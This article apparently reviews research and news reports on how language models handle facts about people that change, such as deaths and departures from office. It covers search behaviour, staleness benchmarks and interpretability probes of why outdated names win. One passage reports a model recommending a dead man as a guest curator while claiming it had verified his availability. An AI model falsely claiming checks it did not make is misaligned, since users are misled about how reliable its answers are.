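Another way to study a model's judgement is to see which questions make it search the web. Pletenev and colleagues put their 400 questions to GPT-4o through its web interface and recorded when it searched. Its searches correlated at 0.66 or higher with both the linguists' labels and the trained classifier's predictions. No measure of uncertainty correlated above 0.36. GPT-4o evidently searched much more on questions whose answers change, either because of its own judgement or because OpenAI had instructed it to.

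Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, ran a similar test on newer models. They mixed 200 questions about well-known facts with 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about well-known facts. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and often abstained instead.

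However, 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with only one of the 200 other questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1, adding points when a model searched and then answered correctly, and subtracting points for most answers given without a search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a time word but only 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one. This matters because questions about people often have no time word. In "Who heads the survey department at Kvartsfjell?", for example, only the tense shows that the question is about the present.

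Products also differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. The models can't differ that much in which facts they treat as changeable, so most of the spread must come from how readily each one searches.

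Search instructions explain part of the difference in how often models search. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140. Search rates are therefore useful for comparing kinds of question within one product, but a high overall rate doesn't show that a model is good at spotting facts that change.

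### Twelve rates instead of two

A model that only sorts facts into lasting and changeable will treat who coaches a football team and who runs a company alike. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) introduces RecencyQA, a dataset for testing finer judgements. It has 4,031 questions on many topics and twelve classes for how soon an answer is expected to change, from "within an hour" through "within a year", "within a few years" and "after many years" to "never".

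Piryani and colleagues tested six open-weight models. Gemma 3 27B chose the exact class most often, 52% of the time, when the prompt included a few examples. When neighbouring classes also count as correct, its score rises to 79%, and Qwen 2.5 72B scores 81% with step-by-step reasoning. Picking a class at random would score 8%, or 24% with neighbours included. So the models can roughly estimate how fast answers change, but they often miss the exact class.

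The reference labels also came from a language model. Piryani and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B on each question 13 times and used its most frequent choice as the label. Six graduate students then judged a sample of 240 questions, with three students judging each one. Their majority choice matched the label 76% of the time, or 81% counting neighbouring classes as matches. The students saw extra context that the models lacked in the main test, so the comparison is loose, but it is fairer to compare Gemma's 52% with 76% than with 100%.

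Piryani and colleagues describe the accuracies as ranging from 24% to 52%, but their main table lists 2.75% for Llama 3 8B when its prompt included examples, which looks like an error. Another of their tables splits what should be the same result into 34.4% on one group of questions and 24.0% on the rest, or about 31.5% overall. The same calculation for Gemma gives the expected 52%. Two other scores, 16% and 22%, are also below the stated range.

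Piryani and colleagues tested six models, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only to help label the questions. The results show that the task was hard for mid-sized open models, and newer ones may well do better.

The scale is also coarse for facts about people. A large company's chief executive and the head coach of Paris Saint-Germain would probably both fall under "a few years". Yet at the constant rates worked out earlier, the chief executive has about a 70% chance of still being in the post after three years, and the coach about 22%. A model could choose the right class for both and still be unable to estimate how likely either answer is to be out of date. Predicting a duration in years, which other researchers have tried, would distinguish the two posts.

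Giving credit for neighbouring classes causes a different problem for facts that change slowly. "After many years" is next to "never", so a model would get credit for predicting that a 40-year-old will never die.

### Rates that depend on the situation

RecencyQA also distinguishes facts that change at a steady rate from facts whose rate of change depends on context. An annual conference gets a new date every year, whereas the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and not at all between them. The rate also depends on context for posts with fixed terms, such as the American presidency.

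Piryani and colleagues treated the rate of change as dependent on context for 1,121 of the questions. They wrote short contexts that called for different classes and checked whether a model changed its answer accordingly. With examples in the prompt, Gemma was right 47% of the time in one context and 45% in the other, but it got both right for only 14.8% of the questions. If its successes in the two contexts were unrelated, that figure would be about 21%. The lower figure suggests that Gemma often gave the same answer in both contexts, even though the correct answers differed.

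The label "context-dependent" is doubtful, though. Piryani and colleagues applied it whenever Llama's 13 answers included more than one class, even if all three newer models had classified the rate as steady. A question about a professor's post would count as context-dependent if some of Llama's answers were "a few years" and others "many years", although the difference may only reflect the model's uncertainty.

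To judge whether a fact is out of date, a model also has to consider how much time has passed. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with conversations in which an assistant looks something up and the user returns to the subject later. The 76 scenarios ranged from archival records, which hardly change, to share prices, with bookings in between. People judged whether the assistant should look the information up again after a shorter or longer gap.

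Cheng and colleagues scored each model by averaging how often it looked again when people thought it should and how often it answered directly when people thought that was fine. A model that always looked again would score 50%, the same as guessing. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. A model needs the same skill to decide whether to check a two-year-old job title, though the scenarios weren't about careers or marriages.

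### Matching a fact to its period

A model may have learned that marriages can end but not when a particular marriage ended. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had learned when particular facts were true. They used TimeStress, a set of 2,003 well-known facts from Wikidata. Each was true for more than three years and stopped being true before 2021. Many concern people's spouses, teams, posts and homes.

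One of the facts is that Lauren Bacall was married to Jason Robards from 1961 to 1969. A model passes a comparison if it gives "Jason Robards" a higher probability when the question is about a correct date, such as 1965, than when it is about an incorrect one, such as 1984. The average fact has 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, divided among years, months and exact days.

The best five of the 18 models won between 72% and 83% of their comparisons, where guessing would win half. But the most consistent model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B, won every comparison for only 6% of the facts.

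The 6% is less bad than it sounds, because an average fact involves roughly 270 comparisons. A model that won each one with 99% probability, independently of the others, would get a perfect score on only about 7% of facts. The kinds of mistake models make are more informative. Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts where a model won at least 95% of the comparisons but not all of them. In 9% of the errors on these facts, the wrong date was at least three times the fact's duration away from its midpoint. For Bacall and Robards, that would mean a date before 1941, when Bacall was at most 16, or after 1990, which anyone who knew the dates of the marriage would rule out.

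Knowledge of the right years also didn't reliably carry over to months and days. When one of the five most consistent models had a perfect score on a fact with one form of date, it missed a perfect score with another form 38% of the time. This is strange, because a couple who were married throughout 1965 were also married in May 1965.

Similar difficulties appear outside biography. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models asked to answer by an earlier year's medical guidelines were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current ones. *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on questions whose answers are lists, found that every model did better on timeless questions than on questions about a particular range of years. A likely reason is that fixed facts recur in the same form throughout the training text, while details of a particular period may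 appear only a few times.

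## How often do models get it wrong when someone has died or changed jobs?

A model that answers from memory will miss changes after its training cutoff, and it gets some earlier ones wrong too. Searching helps a lot, but models still make many errors when the user doesn't ask about a change but the request depends on it.

### Answers from memory

FreshQA, an early test of changing facts, has 600 questions that people wrote to resemble search queries. It groups the questions by how quickly their answers change, and its makers recheck the answers every week. Phukan and colleagues point out that this is manual work and that an answer can still go out of date between checks.

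Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *DyKnow*, avoided the rechecking by grading answers against Wikidata as it stood at the time of the test. They put 130 present-tense questions to 24 models. Of these, 78 were about heads of state and government, 28 about athletes' teams and 24 about the people running large organisations. Wikidata's records of past holders let Mousavi and colleagues count outdated answers separately. These are some of the results, graded against Wikidata's answers for 18 December 2023:

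| Model | Correct | Outdated | Not on Wikidata's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Mixtral Instruct | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| GPT-3 | 42% | 47% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 26% | 42% | 32% |

In every row, most of the wrong answers had once been true. The scores are generous, because Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three phrasings and counted the model as correct if any of them produced the current answer. The subjects were also famous: the largest economies, the companies with the highest revenue and the top athletes of 2023. The same models would score lower today, because more of the posts are now held by someone else.

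*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the date in the question, as in "Who served as the CEO of Apple on 1 January 1998?" GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, missed 28% of the questions with a single date and 24% of those that gave the holder's whole period in office. Scores varied widely by type of post, with models averaging 80 out of 100 on heads of state, 56 on companies, 43 on athletes and 26 on other organisations. Zhu and colleagues suspect that public sources contain few dated details about the less prominent posts. If so, tests that rely on presidents and prime ministers will overstate how well models do on posts such as the head of a survey department.

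### How BlindToChange works

Models in these two tests had no access to the web, but in *BlindToChange*, Phukan and colleagues tested eight models from the first half of 2026 that could search it. They used Wikidata to collect 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office that occurred between February and June 2026. They started in February because the latest training cutoff any of the developers had reported was January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7. Everyone on the list had an English Wikipedia article, and they left out people who had since returned to the same post.

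They then paired two questions about each event. The direct question asks about the change, for example whether a named person is alive. It includes a short description, such as "the British computer scientist", so that the model doesn't look up a namesake. The indirect question asks for recommendations without mentioning the person, who would have been an obvious choice before the event but no longer qualifies.

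Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five indirect requests per event. A model could pass such a request by luck if it happened to recommend other people, so Phukan and colleagues ran each request three times with search switched off and kept it only if the model recommended the person all three times. This also removed events that a model already knew about, which matters because four of the eight developers don't report a cutoff. The filter left 935 of the 10,390 requests about deaths (9%) for Claude Opus 4.7 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model then got up to 200 of its remaining requests of each type, with no more than one per event.

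Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, graded the answers. A direct answer had to state clearly that the person had died or left the post, so vague or evasive answers counted as wrong. An indirect answer failed if it recommended the person in a way that relied on the old fact, but it could still mention them, for instance as a historical figure. One researcher graded 800 of the answers without seeing the automatic grades, and the two sets of grades matched at least 98.5% of the time in every category.

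### One request from start to finish

The painter David Hockney died on 11 June 2026. In one of the indirect requests, someone planning a gallery show about mobile technology in landscape painting wants to commission a large new digital piece. They ask for veteran British artists known for drawing landscapes on an iPad.

Hockney was an excellent answer on 10 June, but two days later he could no longer accept a commission, which made him an impossible one. The request depends on the artist being able to accept, and that was the only fact that had changed. The request itself was the same, and everything about his iPad drawings was still true.

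Qwen3.7-Max answered correctly when asked directly whether Hockney was alive. For the indirect request, it ran four searches, one of which named him ("David Hockney iPad landscapes en plein air Yorkshire Wolds"). The results described the drawings, and the newest dated ones covered a Sotheby's sale in October 2025. None mentioned his death. The model then recommended Hockney as "The Undisputed Master" of the field, so it failed. It could have passed by naming living artists, with or without noting that Hockney would have been the natural choice until June.

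### Results by model and type of event

The table shows how often models avoided the outdated recommendation when answering indirect requests. It covers the six models that Phukan and colleagues tested with search tools from the models' developers, which is how most people would use them. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, and at low effort most of these models didn't reason at all.

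| Model | Deaths, low effort | Deaths, high effort | Posts, low effort | Posts, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 87.5% | 60.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 72.5% | 34.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 32.5% | 34.5% | 68.7% | 72.2% |

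On direct questions about deaths at high effort, five of the six models scored between 96.5% and 100%, and MiMo scored 86%. The median drop from direct to indirect questions was 27.5 points for deaths and 15.0 for posts at high effort, and 40.5 and 18.7 points at low effort. The high-effort gap of "as high as 27.5 points" in the paper's abstract is the median for deaths, and MiMo's gap was 51.5 points.

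The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each model had its own set of requests. Phukan and colleagues also gave five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, an identical set of 200 requests about deaths and the same search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 26.0% at low effort and 90.5% at high effort, the lowest and the highest scores in the group. Kimi-K2.6's score barely changed, from 78.5% to 79.0%.

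An answer can pass the test even if the model didn't notice the change, because the search results may happen to steer it towards other people. That probably didn't happen often, since most of the accepted answers still mentioned the person, typically with a note about the death or departure. A bigger problem is that everyone in the test really has died or left, so a model that answered "no" to every direct question would get a perfect score. *BlindToChange* therefore can't show how often a model wrongly treats someone as dead or no longer in the job.

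The percentages also apply only to facts that have changed, and most facts about people don't change in a given year. The median model in the table missed about 29% of deaths and 16% of departures at high effort. Combining these with the yearly rates for each kind of fact gives a rough idea of how often an obvious recommendation would be out of date after a year:

- For a chief executive, the chance of a departure is about 11%, and 0.11 × 0.16 is about 1.8%.
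- For an 85-year-old American, the chance of death is 7.8%, and 0.078 × 0.29 is about 2.3%.
- For a 40-year-old American, the chance of death is 0.22%, and 0.0022 × 0.29 is about 0.06%.

A model that always answered from memory would be wrong at the full yearly rate, so search removes most of the errors even on indirect requests. These figures are rough because most of the offices in *BlindToChange* are not corporate, and because the events were at most a few months old when they entered the test. Older pages may therefore have dominated the search results more than they would after a full year.

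### What the models searched for

To examine the failures, Phukan and colleagues gave the models a common search tool that recorded every query and result. In the tool's instructions, they included the date and each model's training cutoff, and told the model to search whenever a fact might have changed since the cutoff. But at low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68% of the requests about deaths, and GPT-5.4 ran none on 58.5%. At high effort, Claude still skipped the search on 23% of them, while no other model did so on more than 8%.

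When Claude searched at least twice at low effort, it passed 79% of requests, close to the other models' median of 82%. But because it searched so rarely, it scored 26.5% overall on deaths at low effort with this tool, compared with 90.9% on posts.

When models got a death wrong, it was usually because they hadn't checked whether the person had died. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths came from answers where the model hadn't searched or had searched only for something unrelated to the death, as Qwen did with Hockney. More reasoning helped mainly because it led models to check. Failures of this kind fell by 28.9 points on average when models reasoned more, and scores rose by almost as much, 28.1 points.

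The models checked whether someone still held a post more often than whether the person was still alive. Phukan and colleagues suggest that this is because officeholders change routinely, which would fit the earlier finding that GPT-4o searched more on questions whose answers can change. This is unfortunate when a model is recommending people, because death, though rarer than resignation, rules a person out of far more.

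Some models searched and still got it wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked on Ed Iskenderian, a hot rod pioneer who had died on 4 February 2026, by searching for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025 hot rod cams flathead". All five results predated his death and described his 103rd and 104th birthday celebrations, possibly because the query specified 2025 when it was already 2026. The model recommended him as a guest curator and claimed to have verified that he was available.

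In other cases, the model had retrieved the evidence it needed and still got the answer wrong. GLM-5.1 found a *Sports Illustrated* article headlined "Cal Quarterback Great Craig Morton Dies at 83", then suggested Morton to lead a museum's selection process. Qwen3.7-Max found on Wikipedia that Viktor Orbán served as Hungary's prime minister "from 2010 to 2026", but still listed him as prime minister since 2010. Better searching wouldn't have fixed either answer, because the errors come from how models weigh a stored answer against a new one.

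### Office holders in the news assistants' answers

Journalists have found similar mistakes in consumer products. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Pope Francis had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him in early May. Three of the four assistants named Francis in at least one test when asked "Who is the Pope?"

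The three answers look alike but probably have different causes:

- ChatGPT's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle cited the Wikipedia article about Yle itself, which has nothing to do with popes. The claim most likely came from the model's memory, with an irrelevant link attached.
- Gemini's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS had no link at all. It suggested searching the broadcaster's website for articles about "Pope Francis". This also looks like memory.
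- Copilot's answer, again to NOS, cited the Dutch Wikipedia article about Francis and gave the date of his death, right after calling him the current pope. The system had the evidence and didn't draw the conclusion, as with Craig Morton.

The broadcasters also found answers that named other former office holders as current ones. In answers to Deutsche Welle, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO. Scholz had been out of office for only a few weeks, but Stoltenberg had left the previous October. In an answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, Gemini named Paul Van Tigchelt as justice minister, though he no longer held the post. Both ChatGPT and Gemini also described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility half a year after it had happened.

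The EBU report has no separate count of outdated facts about people, so it doesn't give an error rate for deaths or job changes. Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of 2,709 answers, but that figure covers every kind of factual error, including altered quotations and wrong death tolls. The report does list outdated information among the most common accuracy problems. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

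The BBC found a similar error in an earlier round that it ran alone, using answers from December 2024. According to Nieman Lab, ChatGPT described Ismail Haniyeh as part of the Hamas leadership five months after his assassination in Iran. The share of answers given to the BBC with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in that round to 25% in the later one, even though the later round used free versions of all four products and the earlier one used paid versions of three. This is weak evidence of improvement, because each round had only a few hundred answers and the methods differed slightly.

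ChatGPT still sometimes named the wrong pope months after Leo XIV succeeded Francis. The National Catholic Register reported that on 31 October 2025 it told a user there had never been a Pope Leo XIV. When another user corrected it, the chatbot replied that "Pope Leo XIV does not exist" and that Francis was still pope "as of right now (October 2025)". Other users got the right answer at the time. Including the date made the error worse, because a reader would take it as a sign that the system had checked, when it had only combined the current date with an old fact.

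For the more recent *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions. Most of the answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure. The questions were mainly about public information and civic topics rather than people's careers.

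### Living people reported dead

The American humour columnist Dave Barry had the opposite experience from Hockney. PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead* reports that the AI-written summary at the top of Google's search results gave his date of death as 20 November 2024, though he was alive. The summary had his photograph and his Pulitzer Prize right. After Barry reported the error through Google's feedback form, the summary dropped the accurate account of his career but still listed him as dead. Later it described another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester who had died.

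The most likely explanation is that the system merged two people with the same name. This can happen even when every page is accurate and up to date, so fresher search results wouldn't prevent it. The system would need to compare other details, such as profession, age or home town, before linking an obituary to a person.

TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* put the question to five AI assistants, and all of them, including Google's Gemini, answered correctly. Google eventually corrected its search summary. One company's products can therefore give different answers about whether someone is alive, probably because they draw on different pages or combine them differently. A handful of public cases can't show how common this mistake is, and the tests of outdated answers don't measure it.

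Models can also make a third kind of error about people who have died, which is to get a fixed fact wrong. In the BBC's first round, Perplexity correctly said that the broadcaster Michael Mosley had died but gave the wrong date. Outdated information doesn't explain the error, because a newer page would have given the same date of death as an older one. Perplexity may have invented the date or copied it from an unreliable source.

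### Why a search can return old facts

Writers generally use the present tense for things that are true when they write, and the page stays online afterwards. A model that retrieves an old page, like the invented entry for Nora Tveit, has to interpret the present tense as applying to the page's date, if one is given.

Claude Opus 4.7 ran into this problem in *BlindToChange* when it made a sensible search for current Indian chief ministers who had once been railway minister. The search returned the West Bengal government's undated page "Meet the Chief Minister", which still listed Mamata Banerjee, although she had left office on 9 May 2026. Claude learned from another search that the chief minister of Bihar had resigned in April, but it didn't check whether the same had happened in West Bengal. In the broadcasters' study, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford",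 based on a BBC article from 2006.

Search tools make these errors more likely because they look mainly for text on the right topic. A 2020 page about a person's achievements can match a request better than a short notice of their death. For someone with a long career, the older pages will far outnumber the new ones, at least for a while.

Models aren't very good at discounting outdated text they are given. Zhu and colleagues asked 15 models for current facts, such as who holds a post, and included a paragraph of outdated information. GPT-4o gave the current answer 62% of the time, Qwen 2.5 72B 39% and GPT-3.5 22%. Some of those failures must be due to ignorance, since a model with an early training cutoff might not have known the current answer anyway. Phukan and colleagues cite a test called HoH in which outdated documents made answers worse even though the search had also returned current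 ones.

Newer models still have trouble with official texts. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tested nine recent models on Bangladeshi customs rules, which the government amends often. When the prompt contained the wrong version of a rule, accuracy reached only 26.7%. Customs rules in a mixture of Bangla and English are much harder than job titles, so this figure doesn't apply to facts about people. But models might also have trouble rejecting wrong information about people, since in this study they were better at locating the right version of a rule than at rejecting a wrong one.

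A single death can also make many stored sentences false at once. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of Queen Elizabeth II as an example. Suppose a system's document collection contains the sentence "Queen Elizabeth II is head of state of Scotland". A new article then reports that she has died and that her oldest son has become King Charles III. The system adds the article but keeps the old sentence. If someone asks who is Scotland's head of state, the old sentence matches the question almost perfectly, while the article may not mention Scotland at all. The Queen was head of state of 15 countries when she died, so the collection could easily contain the same error 15 times.

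Their method, ERASE, tries to correct the collection when a new document arrives, before anyone asks a question. It works in three steps:

1. The system retrieves the stored facts that are most similar to the new document.
2. A language model decides whether the document supports each of these facts, leaves it unaffected or makes it false. It marks false facts with the date and, where possible, rewrites them, so that Charles replaces Elizabeth in the sentence about Scotland.
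3. The model extracts new facts from the document and adds them with their dates.

Li and colleagues tested ERASE on 1,149 news articles that reported changes such as new office holders, and on artificial conversations between people whose circumstances change. Compared with ordinary retrieval, it raised accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points with the Mixtral model and by 6 to 10 with Llama 3 8B.

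ERASE did no better than ordinary retrieval when a change had to be inferred in several steps. If Bob moves from Microsoft to Google, for instance, he also stops being a colleague of everyone at Microsoft, but a conversation about his new job may not mention any of them. ERASE looks only at stored facts that resemble the new document, so it can miss consequences like these. The sentence about Scotland is arguably a similar case, since the article about the Queen's death doesn't connect Charles to Scotland by name.

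The method also needs a collection that its owner can edit, such as a company's internal documents or an assistant's notes. Nobody can edit the whole web this way, so a search engine will keep finding the article about Ed Iskenderian's 104th birthday party, which will still be accurate about that day.

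## Why does a model repeat an old answer, and can its internal state reveal it?

Suppose someone asks two models in December 2026 where Nora Tveit works, and both answer "Kvartsfjell", although she moved to the University of Oslo that spring. One model has a June 2025 cutoff, so its training text can't mention the move. The other has a September 2026 cutoff, and its training text included three pages about her new job but two hundred older pages that list her at Kvartsfjell.

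The model with the earlier cutoff needs new information, from a search or further training. The model with the later cutoff may already contain the right answer, and rewording the question might bring it out.

A model may also fail to learn about a change that happened before its cutoff because hardly any pages reported it. The model then has no better answer to give, much as with a change after the cutoff.

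### Older names that win over newer ones

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for cases where a model has learned the names of both the earlier and later office holders but answers with the earlier one. They collected 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. In each case, the earlier holder had served at least 180 days, and any gap or overlap between the two terms lasted at most 60 days. Software checked these conditions, but the team had not yet finished checking a sample by hand.

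The researchers tested four open-weight base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no chat training. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model a plain question, such as "Who is the head coach of Inter Milan?", and a dated version, such as "As of 2020, who was the head coach of Inter Milan?" The date always fell within the term of the position's newer holder.

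The models didn't have to write an answer. Hossain and colleagues compared how probable each model found the two names, using the average log probability per token so that long names weren't at a disadvantage:

score(name | question) = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n.

A change counts as a conflict for a model if

score(older name | plain question) > score(newer name | plain question), and

score(newer name | dated question) > score(older name | dated question).

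For example, the older name might score −0.9 and the newer one −1.2 on the plain question, then −1.0 and −0.7 on the dated one. Adding the date reverses the order, so the newer name must already have been a candidate on the plain question.

A model that knows neither name could also reverse the order by chance. Hossain and colleagues therefore kept a change only if the newer name scored at least −3 on the dated question, or about 5% per token. This filter is lenient, because a four-token name that just passes has a total probability of e⁻¹², about six in a million, and the model would almost never write it.

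A name can also pass the filter because it is a good guess. Opinion polls alone could lead a model with a December 2023 cutoff to rate Keir Starmer as likely to be British prime minister in late 2024. So passing the filter doesn't prove that the model learned of the change.

| Model | Changes that passed the filter | Conflicts among them | Newer name wins with a date in front | Newer name wins with an instruction to be up to date |
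|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% | 19.3% |

The share of conflicts depends on the filter. With a stricter threshold of −2, far fewer changes pass and the shares rise to between 7% and 14%. Hossain and colleagues warn that these figures don't estimate how often users run into the problem, because every record is a post whose holder changed.

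Conflicts were most common for heads of state, followed by chief executives in most models. Training text probably contains both names many times for such prominent posts. In the three larger models, conflicts peaked for changes in 2020 and 2021, which left the newer holder only a few years to appear in the training text. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the models give the older name because it appeared more often in training. That seems likely, but they didn't vary the amount of text to test it.

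### What a date in the question does

The last two columns of the table cover only the conflicts. Putting a date such as "In 2020:" before the plain question made the newer name win in 61% to 81% of them. An instruction to answer with the current fact was much less effective.

The figures for the date are less impressive than they look, because a change counts as a conflict only if a date in the question already led the model to favor the newer name. A second way of writing the date should therefore usually work too. It failed in 19% to 39% of cases, which suggests that many of these preferences depend on the exact wording.

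Adding a date to the question also switched some preferences from the newer name to the older one. Across all 8,746 changes, Llama preferred the newer name 46.0% of the time on the plain question and 50.5% on the dated one. The date switched 7.3% of the changes to the newer name, so it must have switched about 2.8% to the older name. In the smallest Qwen model, the date switched 2.4% to the newer name and 1.9% to the older one, so most of that model's conflicts could be near-ties that any rewording might reverse.

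The models preferred the older name for 53% to 54% of all the changes, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Many of the posts are obscure: the data include places called Fântânele, a name that several Romanian communes share, and a small model probably knows few of their mayors. Adding a date reversed 5% to 14% of the preferences for the older name. In the other cases, the models had probably never learned the newer name well enough for a date to help.

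Hossain and colleagues also let the models write freely on conflicts they had set aside for testing. When the prompt began with a date, the models produced the newer name only 1% to 15% of the time. Often they didn't name anyone, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Qwen 2.5 7B did worse with the date. The newer name fell from 21% of its answers to 15%, and the older name rose from 10% to 26%. These percentages come from only 39 cases, and chat models would answer the question more often. Still, a higher score for the right name doesn't guarantee that the model will write it.

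### Where the date takes effect

Hossain and colleagues used *activation patching* to find where in the model the date has its effect. They ran a model on the dated question and saved its activations at the last token of the prompt. Then they ran it on the plain question and replaced only the last-token activation at one layer with the saved one. If the model now ranked the newer name above the older one, the saved activation at that layer was enough to change the ranking.

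This worked in 72% to 85% of the conflicts at the best layer for each model. It did almost nothing in roughly the first 60% of the layers. The effect was strongest across the last six layers of both Qwen models, the last nine of Llama and the last 14 of Mistral.

The high success rates in the last layers are partly a result of the method. The final activation at the last token determines the first token of the answer, so copying it from the dated run makes the answer start as it did in that run. Llama's best layer was its last. Copying activations from early layers had no effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the date starts to influence the last token only late in the computation.

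Patching doesn't show that the late layers store the preference for the older name. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues averaged the difference between dated and plain activations and added this average to the plain run. On held-out conflicts, adding it at the best patching layer made the newer name win 32% to 54% of the time. Adding it at layer 2 or 3, where patching had almost no effect, worked at least as well in all four models.

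They also compared this edit with a random one of the same size. On the full set of conflicts, the targeted edit switched the answer to the newer name in 29% to 62% of cases, and the random edit did so in 18% to 31%. The direction of the edit therefore matters, but the random edit caused enough reversals to suggest, again, that the two names were nearly tied in many of the conflicts. In Mistral and Llama, the random edit even produced the newer name more often than the instruction to be up to date did.

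The models mostly had conflicts over different changes. Of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared 38. Hossain and colleagues tentatively take this as a sign that having similarly recent training data matters more than being in the same model family. But the Qwen models had fewer conflicts to share, and both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce given each model's total, so the comparison doesn't favour either explanation.

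### Conflicts are hard to detect

Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to detect, from the activations on the plain question, when a model is about to give an older name although it has learned the newer one. No organisation or country appeared in both the training and test data. The probe's AUROC was 0.47 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.57 for the larger one, 0.60 for Llama and 0.66 for Mistral, where 0.5 is guessing. At their main threshold, it caught between 3% and 23% of these cases.

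An earlier version of the test allowed records about the same country or organisation in both parts of the data. It gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69, so some of the apparent success came from recognising the organisation.

A system could skip detection and simply add a date to every question. In a control group without conflicts, adding a date changed the preferred name only 2% to 7% of the time. But Hossain and colleagues chose each date to fall within the newer holder's term, and a user often doesn't know when a new holder took over. Today's date is the natural choice for a question about the present, but it may be much later than anything in the model's training text.

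### Answers about posts that changed after the cutoff

Elbadry and colleagues studied changes that a model's training text should not contain. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 posts and ownerships, each with a year between 2010 and 2026. The questions cover heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, including some companies. A fact counts as changed for a model if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder in April 2026.

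They asked six chat models with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024 the questions and compared the answers with the full list of past holders. The examples below come from Llama 2, and the counts combine all six models.

| Category in the study | Changed since the cutoff? | Answer | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Right | Mark Carney for the Bank of England in 2014 | 2,615 |
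| Anachronism | No | Someone who left before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) | 1,903 |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (it was Luis Enrique) | 454 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Josh Shapiro) | 396 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (it was Jelavić) | 2,139 |

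Only the answers in the "obsolete-current" row are what a well-informed model with an old cutoff would give. Tuchel left Paris in 2020, almost two years before Llama 2's cutoff, so "Tuchel" would have been outdated even on the cutoff date. When models named a past holder of a post that had since changed, about half of those answers (454 of 850) named someone who had left before the cutoff, so the cutoff can't fully explain them. The models may have given an older name because it appeared more often in their training data, or because they never learned the later one.

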